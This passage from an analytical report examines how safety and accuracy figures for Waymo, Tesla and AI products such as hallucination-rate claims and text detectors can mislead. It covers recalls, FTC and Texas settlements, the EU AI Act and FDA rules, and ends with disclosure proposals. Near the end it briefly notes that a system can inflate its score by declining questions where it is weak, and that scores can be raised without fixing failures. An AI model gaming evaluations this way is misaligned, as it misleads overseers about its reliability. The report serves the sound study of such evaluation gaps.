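Waymo, the self-driving unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen US cities. Its safety figures avoid several of the problems described in the earlier sections. Waymo counts crashes, which are easier to verify than wrong answers, divides them by miles driven, and reports the serious ones separately. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation. The figures are excellent, but they did not indicate why California would bar the cars from its freeways in November 2026.

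### Waymo compared with human drivers

On its safety website, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over the 271.3 million driverless miles the cars had covered in five areas by the end of June 2026. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
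|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 | about 58 |

The human baseline comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights the baseline toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo counts all of its own crashes, whoever was at fault.

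Waymo also adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. The airbag comparison also gives 82% without this correction, so the result doesn't depend on the correction.

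Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the national rate for 2022 was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it compares itself with the rate for crashed vehicles. Using the rate for crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

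The 82% reduction is an average over very different cities. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% lower than the human baseline in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles, mostly because the human baseline is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates were 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. If Waymo moved cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the overall reduction would shrink even if the cars drove as before. The reduction also varies by type of crash, from 96% for intersection crashes to 48% for rear-end crashes.

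eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* cites a study of about 56 million miles that found Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers. Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. One objection is that the human baseline includes old cars with fewer safety features. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent models driven by people, and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

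The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than them in Austin. Waymo's own figures now show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of crashes. The institute's result for Austin is also less certain because Waymo had driven little there by the end of 2024.

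The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive person would probably crash less often than the average. Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive. Waymo also doesn't adjust for time of day, and its cities get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. These differences seem unlikely to explain away an 82% reduction, but they limit the result to places like those where Waymo has driven.

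### Tesla's figures

Tesla has advertised an even larger advantage. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, it gave one crash per 6.36 million miles for drivers using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, compared with one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it and about one per 702,000 miles for the United States as a whole.

The first problem is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where cars crash less often per mile. Suppose that cars crash once per 2 million miles on highways and once per 500,000 miles elsewhere, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of other miles are on highways, cars will average one crash per 1.5 million miles with Autopilot and one per 645,000 without it. Autopilot looks more than twice as safe, although in this example it has no effect on the crash rate on either type of road.

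A person also supervises Autopilot. If the system steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over in time, there is no crash to count. The figure therefore measures how safe the car and driver are together, and can't show how safe the car would be alone. The same is true of Tesla's newer figures for the system it calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Finally, Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deploys, while national statistics based on police reports include many milder crashes. According to Waymo's data, an airbag deploys in a human-driven car about once per 943,000 miles in the cities where Waymo operates, which is close to Tesla's crash figure for its cars driven without Autopilot. This comparison is rough because the roads differ, but it suggests that much of the gap between manually driven Teslas and the national average could come from the definition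 of a crash.

### What 271 million miles can establish

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. The US traffic death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

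Waymo has driven almost that far, but it has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. At four million miles a week from the end of June 2026, Waymo would reach 435 million in about 41 weeks, provided there were no more deaths.

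Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes statistically, and it doesn't publish a fatal crash rate. Since only about three crashes caused serious injury or death, at most three can have been fatal. The upper confidence bound on the rate is 1.7 per 100 million miles if one crash was fatal and 2.9 if three were. Neither is low enough to show that the cars match RAND's figure for human drivers. That figure is also an imperfect comparison for Waymo because it includes rural roads and freeways.

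The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Allowing for chance, the true reduction in injury crashes could be anywhere from about 79% to 85%. The three crashes that caused serious injury or death are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over the same distance, which would still be 85% below the human baseline.

These calculations treat crashes as independent and combine every version of the software. Waymo explains, correctly, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison. But the combined average is weak evidence about the newest version, and one update can introduce a fault into thousands of cars.

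### School buses

In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only the Atlanta incident, which the agency found in a media report. The agency judged that other cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

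*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes a fault in a software release dated 20 August. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on to clear the road, because the software misclassified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo engineers identified the fault in October. The company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

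Cars continued to pass buses after the update. The Austin school district, whose buses have cameras, had documented 19 cases by late November. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. But by late January the count had reached 23, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the violations had continued after the December recall.

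The software wasn't always the only cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, also reports that five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the same bus.

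In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). This is encouraging, although a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

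### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo's first recall over freeway construction zones, which followed two sets of incidents the next spring. In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

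The new software didn't solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

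California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It also paused freeway service in its other markets.

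Later that month Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal problem, but at the end of November it was still working on the closed-lane problem.

### Why the crash rate didn't show these failures

Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 29 cases of Waymos passing buses, and Waymo's recalls describe 24 incidents in closed freeway lanes. None of these 53 incidents led to a collision, so they added nothing to the crash rate. The table shows how the published comparison would have changed if each had injured someone. It does not include the miles driven since June.

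| | Injury crashes | Reduction | Serious or fatal crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 183 | 82% | 3 | 95% |
| All 53 cause minor injuries | 236 | 77% | 3 | 95% |
| All 53 cause serious injuries | 236 | 77% | 56 | 3% |

In the extreme case in the last row, the reduction in injury crashes would still be impressive, but the benefit for serious injuries would almost vanish. The 53 lucky escapes are therefore a good reason to examine how the cars behave near children and road crews, whatever the injury rate.

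Collision avoidance, as well as luck, could explain why the cars hit no children. Waymo says this system and the sensors kept working as the cars passed the buses, so a car that wrongly drove on might still have braked for a child. If a car had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone each time it passed a bus, a fleet would cause an average of one injury per 1,000 passes. That injury would add one crash to the count used to calculate the crash rate, as happened on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

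Miles are also a poor denominator for these faults, because most miles involve no school bus or closed lane. The 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is one per 1.2 million miles, slightly more often than the cars are in injury crashes. Illegal passes per stopped bus, for Waymo and for human drivers, would be a more useful rate. The five other vehicles in Austin suggest that the human rate is well above zero. Waymo says it considered human rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the rate for Waymo or for human drivers.

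Another reason the 82% figure doesn't reflect the freeway failures is that Waymo's baseline excludes freeways. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The figure therefore doesn't apply to the roads from which California barred the cars.

These faults also tend to occur in clusters, because every car runs much the same software. Seven Waymos entered a closed lane on a single day. The fleet can repeat one mistake wherever the same situation arises, like the agent in an earlier example that always fails on the same ten tasks.

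### What companies must report

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers fully automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, and applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Operators of driverless cars must report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and also crashes with minor damage. NHTSA publishes the reports, which include the highest level of injury and whether airbags deployed. A third set of amendments, which took effect in June 2025, removed postcodes from the form, but NHTSA put them back that September.

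The order doesn't require companies to publish their total miles, so the public federal reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has five times as many crashes as one with 10 crashes in 500,000 miles, but only a quarter of the crash rate. The reports also omit the day and location of each crash and the number of people hurt. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and the day and location of each of its crashes.

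The order covers only crashes, so it didn't require a report when a Waymo passed a school bus or drove through a construction zone without hitting anything. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), a repost of an article from The Verge, describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such a delay could lead to a death without counting as a crash. NHTSA can still learn about these failures through investigations and recalls, but it first heard about the school-bus case from the news.

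### Total harm and repeatable faults

The best argument for judging Waymo by its overall crash rate is that injuries matter more than alarming videos. Waymo's cars had passed school buses without injuring anyone. If officials had shut down the whole service over those incidents and human drivers had covered the same four million miles a week, there would have been about 12 more injury crashes each week, based on the published rates. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

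The estimate assumes that each Waymo mile replaces a mile of human driving, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. Because Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human rate, the service still reduces injuries as long as more than 18% of its miles replace human driving. Waymo also cites a later RAND study, which modelled the choice between introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers and waiting until they are much safer. In the model, introducing them earlier generally prevented more harm.

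This is a strong argument against shutting down the service, but officials have other options. California barred the cars only from freeways and left them on the surface streets, where Waymo has shown that they are safer. The ban gave up none of the benefit that Waymo has demonstrated, although it may have lost some that nobody has measured yet. Austin's school district had made an even narrower request, asking Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo updated its software for school buses in under two weeks without taking the fleet off the road.

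But a fix may not work. Cars passed buses after the first update and entered closed lanes after the second, and a routine software change had caused the school-bus fault in the first place. The overall crash rate can't show whether the latest fix is any better, but a count for each kind of situation could. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped school buses and passed none, the upper confidence bound would be 1 illegal pass per 1,000 buses. Cameras on the buses could supply much of that evidence before any child is hurt.

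## What regulators and courts have required of accuracy claims

Federal crash reports let outsiders count driverless-car collisions, but most AI products have no comparable public record. Regulators usually examine an accuracy figure only after they suspect that it misleads buyers. US authorities have examined claims by at least four companies for this reason, and all four settled, so no court decided whether the claims were false. The cases are therefore better evidence of what regulators demand than of how often the products fail.

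### Pieces Technologies and 1 error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. Texas investigated the advertised rates under its consumer protection law and announced a settlement in September 2024 (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). The state concluded that the rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals, but that conclusion does not establish the true rate.

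A year earlier, the company had announced a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, a figure a hundred times higher than the one in the Texas case (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It said it had generated more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients. The summary at the top of the announcement gave the rate as "<.001", without a percent sign. That is 0.1% written as a fraction, but with a percent sign added it becomes the figure in the Texas case.

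Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

| Advertised rate | Most severe errors in 1 million summaries | In 5.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 1,000 | 5,400 |
| Under 0.001% | 10 | 54 |

Both claims could be true, since the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was improving rapidly and predicted that it would fall below 1 in a million. Or someone may have added a percent sign to a number meant as a fraction. A hospital couldn't tell which had happened without knowing how Pieces had measured the rate. The 2023 figures work out at about 14 summaries per patient. If every severe error affected a different patient, up to 1 patient in 72 could have had one at the higher rate, compared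 with 1 in 7,200 at the lower rate.

The settlement deals mainly with this lack of explanation. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces must also tell customers what types of data and models it used, what the products are for, and what risks and limitations it knows about or could reasonably discover. It must also warn them about misuse that could make errors or harm more likely. The agreement lasts five years.

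Pieces denies wrongdoing and says it reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it accused the state of misrepresenting the settlement. Pieces says the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products and concerns only how it reported hallucination rates. It also says there was no evidence of risk to the public, and that the state can end the agreement after one year if Pieces asks.

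Pieces paid no fine, although state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). Neither the settlement nor the lack of a fine shows whether the figure was right.

Pieces also argued that it had to develop its own scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries because the industry has no standard one. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the company's definition of "severe" more important. If the company classed a wrong dose as "moderate", its rate of severe hallucinations would fall without any change to the software.

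The required disclosures could help a hospital ask how thoroughly a product had been tested for rare, serious failures. As calculated earlier, supporting a claimed failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 graded cases without a failure. Pieces had produced more than enough summaries, but if a clinician took five minutes to check each one, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. If a hospital learned that clinicians had checked only 5,000 summaries, it would know that the claim rested on something else, perhaps an automatic grader.

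Pieces has to explain a metric only if it advertises one. If it stopped publishing a rate, it could avoid this duty, but it would still have to warn customers about the risks it knows of.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Under the agency's 1984 policy on substantiation, the amount of evidence required depends on the product, the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider adequate. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of evidence, such as a laboratory test, the company must have at least that evidence.

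Workado, an Arizona company, advertised that its detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or a chatbot had written a text. Students in Norway had developed the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted their test results online. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company hadn't tested the model on the marketing copy and other everyday writing that its customers submitted.

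The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. On a mix of human-written and AI-written text from other sources, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado still told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that the detector worked on text from several chatbots besides ChatGPT.

The FTC's own publicity then blurred the difference between two of these figures. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC described 53% as the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the 53.2% is a hit rate, which leaves out human-written text. If both figures come from the same test, and half the texts in it were human-written, the results for 2,000 texts would look like this:

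| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI-written texts | 532 | 468 |
| 1,000 human-written texts | 42 | 958 |

The detector would then be right about 1,490 of the 2,000 texts, or 74.5%. The comparison with a coin toss, as the FTC used it in the complaint, is fair for a marketer who submits only AI-written copy to see whether a detector would catch it. But it is badly wrong for a student worried about a false accusation, because a coin toss would wrongly flag about 500 of the human-written texts, while this detector would flag 42. Workado's claim was still far from what its evidence supported, since 74.5% accuracy means about 15 times as many errors as 98.3%.

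The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep records of its tests, including why it thinks the test data suit the product's expected uses. This is a good requirement because the problem was the choice of test data. The records must also cover the mix of cases, any steps to keep training data out of the test, and analyses such as confusion matrices, which are tables of right and wrong results like the one above.

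Workado doesn't have to publish any of this. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement about the supporting evidence on the company's website within a day of making a claim. The final order omits that duty, although one of its definitions still mentions a provision on public statements. Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing, and one also asked that Workado disclose its detector's effectiveness online. The FTC declined both requests because it considered the existing terms sufficient.

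The order imposes no fine, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The company had to email its subscribers about the settlement. Each later violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

### Zero bias and all weapons

IntelliVision sells facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. It claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was among the most accurate on the market, and had been trained on millions of faces. In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create multiple versions of the same faces.

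The US standards agency NIST had tested IntelliVision's algorithms and found that their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. In December 2023 the algorithms ranked outside the top 100 on how often they failed to recognise that two images showed the same person.

The FTC's proposed order, which it later finalised, bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing. The company must also document how many images and how many different people each test included. If the company counted 20 altered versions of each face as separate cases, a test on 5,000 people could look like a test on 100,000. The documentation must also include demographic information where applicable, and anything that contradicts the results.

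Evolv sells scanners that look for weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that the company falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. The school increased the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate.

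That 50% figure is also unclear without a denominator. If it is the share of students who set off a false alarm, 1,000 arrivals would mean about 500 needless searches. If it is the share of alarms that are false, and the scanner finds one weapon that morning, there would be only one false alarm. The first reading is far more plausible because weapons are rare.

According to NBC Chicago, the FTC said in its court filing that detection depends largely on the sensitivity level the user chooses, and that higher levels cause more false alarms. Evolv's two main claims were therefore hard to meet together. A demonstration at high sensitivity could support the claim about weapons, and one at low sensitivity could support the claim about harmless items, but a school has to use one setting at a time.

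The settlement, set out in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), restricts Evolv's claims and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv described these as schools that had contracted for the scanners between April 2022 and June 2023. Commissioner Holyoak dissented in part, objecting that the cancellation remedy rewrote existing contracts. But for a school that had relied on the claims, the right to cancel is probably worth more than a promise of more accurate advertising.

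### When a true average misleads

The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it gives to reasonable consumers, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive. If the advertisement targets a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

Courts have upheld this rule in cases about numbers. Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk. Kraft did use that much, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements led people to believe a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1992. The tobacco company Lorillard truthfully advertised that its Old Gold cigarettes were the lowest in nicotine and tar in a magazine's tests, but the differences between brands were too small to matter to health. A court ruled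 against the company in 1950 because the advertisements had used part of the truth to give a false impression.

In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) made a similar argument about ambiguous words in the IntelliVision case. He wrote that bias can be defined in ways other than unequal error rates, but that IntelliVision hadn't said which definition it meant and so needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. One was that the software made errors equally often for all groups, which was false.

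The word "accurate" is at least as ambiguous. "99% accurate" could be measured over claims, answers, benchmark questions or everyday use. If Ferguson's reasoning extends to accuracy, a company that doesn't say which it means would need evidence for every meaning a customer might reasonably assume. A company could avoid most of this problem by writing "99% of claims in a random sample of answers were accurate".

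The invented assistant from earlier is right 99.3% of the time overall but only 90% of the time in medical emergencies. I expect it would be lawful to give the 99.3% in an advertisement that shows someone asking for a recipe, because that seems unlikely to deceive anybody. I expect the same figure would be deceptive in an advertisement that shows a parent asking whether a child needs an ambulance, because many viewers would apply it to that question, and the company's own data put accuracy in emergencies at 90%.

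None of these AI cases involved a company whose figure was a correct average over its customers' actual use, so whether such a figure can be deceptive is still untested for AI products. Workado comes closest, because its 98.3% was a real result, but the company applied it to the wrong kind of text and also made false statements about how the detector had been trained.

Saying nothing about a rare failure is harder to challenge as deception. A 1984 FTC case concerned International Harvester's gasoline tractors, which could spray hot fuel when someone loosened the fuel cap. About a dozen people had suffered serious burns from some 1.3 million tractors, a rate just under 0.001%. The commissioners found that the company's silence wasn't deceptive, because buyers don't assume that a machine is free of every rare hazard. But they found it unfair, because the injuries were severe, owners couldn't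 avoid a danger they didn't know about, and a proper warning would have cost little.

The tractor rate matches the one Pieces advertised, but it is per tractor over many years, while Pieces' rate is per summary. In the tractor case, the FTC didn't treat rarity as an excuse for failing to warn people. An unfairness case against an AI company would still require evidence of substantial injury, and regulators may prefer to allege deception, which is simpler. One group that commented on the Workado settlement asked the FTC to call the company's conduct unfair as well as deceptive, and the agency declined.

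Substantiation law also gives companies a reason to publish less. A company that reports a 10% error rate on emergencies must be able to support that figure, but it has little to substantiate if it only calls its assistant "helpful." Google's statement that the vast majority of AI Overviews are factual is more specific than "helpful," but it would be hard to say what error rate would make it false.

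### Liability for individual answers

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, as Bonk reported. The court based its ruling on individual falsehoods, not an error rate, so the problem of averages did not arise.

However, lawsuits are a poor way to find out how common such failures are. Someone has to notice the false answer, keep proof of it and be able to sue, and a court that rules on a few statements has no need to sample the rest. Such a ruling can give a company a strong reason to prevent serious errors, but it doesn't require the company to measure or publish them.

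### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than US advertising law by requiring some companies to state how accurate their systems are. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, exam monitoring and emergency triage, and AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and it requires their instructions to state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must describe how the system performs for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used.

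Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that a company must prepare for regulators. The documentation must include the system's overall expected accuracy, its accuracy for specific groups, the test data, signed test reports, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system.

These rules could reveal a failure that affects a recognisable group. For example, if a text detector counted as high-risk and was meant for use on non-native writers, its maker would have to document its accuracy on their writing as well as overall.

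Other rare, serious failures would be easier to miss. For example, a model may invent answers to questions about a missing image. Those questions are not a group of people, so the failure would have to come under "foreseeable circumstances", which covers it only if the company knows about the problem or should have anticipated it. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of test cases, require an upper confidence bound or specify how to weigh serious errors against minor ones. A company could report 98% accuracy after 200 tests and appear to have met the duty to declare a figure.

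Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply some of this detail in technical standards. A company that follows a standard will be presumed to comply with the law once the EU has formally adopted the reference to that standard. The bodies missed their 2025 deadline, which was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, Articles 13 and 15 don't require anyone to publish an accuracy figure.

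Access to the figures will also vary. Companies must give the instructions to the organisations that use their systems and, for many listed uses, must also enter the instructions in a public EU database. The database requirement does not cover instructions for law-enforcement systems, so the public may not see the error rates of police facial recognition. Regulators receive the technical documentation on request.

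These duties mostly don't apply to general chatbots and AI search answers, because their makers don't offer them for a high-risk purpose. A company that sold hospitals a chatbot to prioritize emergency patients would have to declare its accuracy, but the same model can answer a consumer's question about chest pain without any such declaration. Separate rules for general-purpose models require documentation, and developers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Regulators could learn of a rare, serious failure from those reports, but the reports don't give users a failure rate.

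### US rules for health software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The evidence it requires depends on the device's type and risk. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, FDA rules require the labelling to summarise the test methods, data and results, including breakdowns by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. A reader of that summary would be able to tell if the software never reported a tumour.

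Even a good summary can miss a rare failure. For example, an uncommon type of cancer might appear in only a few of the test scans.

The FDA's reporting rules are better suited to such cases. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. A near miss can therefore be reportable, whereas the crash-reporting order doesn't cover a driverless car illegally passing a school bus. The FDA publishes many of these reports, but no one can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often the devices were used. Failures can also go unreported because a hospital may not realise that software contributed to a missed diagnosis.

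Congress has exempted some medical software from the device rules. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA relaxed its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026. The exemption relies on a doctor to catch mistakes, but a doctor is more likely to notice a wrong dose on the screen than a test that the software failed to suggest. Such omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

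A different rule covers prediction tools that come with certified electronic health records. Since January 2025, the suppliers of those records have had to let hospital staff see information about each tool, including its intended use, uses to avoid, and measures of validity and fairness. They must also show results from outside data, or indicate that none are available. For a product like Epic's sepsis model, hospitals would have seen from an empty entry that nobody had checked the advertised AUC elsewhere.

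The rule lets the supplier choose which measure to report, so it could give an AUC and leave out the share of alerts that are false. If a hospital adds a tool from another company, the record system's supplier must provide fields for the same information but doesn't have to fill them in. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

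Consumer chatbots usually fall outside both sets of health rules, because they aren't part of a hospital's records and their makers generally say they are not for diagnosis or treatment. The FTC could act if a company advertised a misleading accuracy figure for health questions. But if it published no figure, neither the FTC's substantiation rule nor the FDA's device rules would ordinarily require the company to say how often its chatbot gets emergencies wrong.

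## What a disclosure standard could reasonably ask for

Usually no rule requires a company to publish its error rate for emergencies, so several researchers have suggested what developers should publish. Their proposals differ in what they would reveal, what they would cost and how easily a company could comply without being candid.

### Published proposals

Gans would keep the usual benchmark average and add three results: the spread of scores between topics, a score weighted by what people ask, and a separate test for rare, costly failures. He suggests weighted scores for a few typical settings, such as consumer chat and office work. If a system can decline questions, he also wants its coverage, the share of questions it answers, because otherwise it can score well by declining questions on topics where it is weak.

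Most of this takes little extra work, since evaluators usually have the topic scores already, but the weighted score requires usage data, which outsiders rarely have. The spread between topics also doesn't show how serious the errors are. The invented assistant's lowest score is 80%, for unusual questions, so a report of its worst topic would leave out the 90% for medical emergencies. Only the separate test could reveal that problem, but if the test were public, a developer could train its model on it.

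Gans also argues that the choice of measure affects what developers fix. On his bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, a benchmark that counts each span once improves by the same amount wherever the builder adds a pylon. For people walking across, a pylon in the middle of a long span reduces the average error 16 times as much as one in the middle of a short span.

The reliability profile from Rabanser and colleagues would show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time and whether its confidence falls when it is more likely to be wrong. It takes at least a dozen runs per task instead of one, because the protocol runs each task five times, tries five rewordings, and then adds simulated faults and altered tools. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves beyond a trial, with stricter requirements for agents that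 act without human review. They also warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures.

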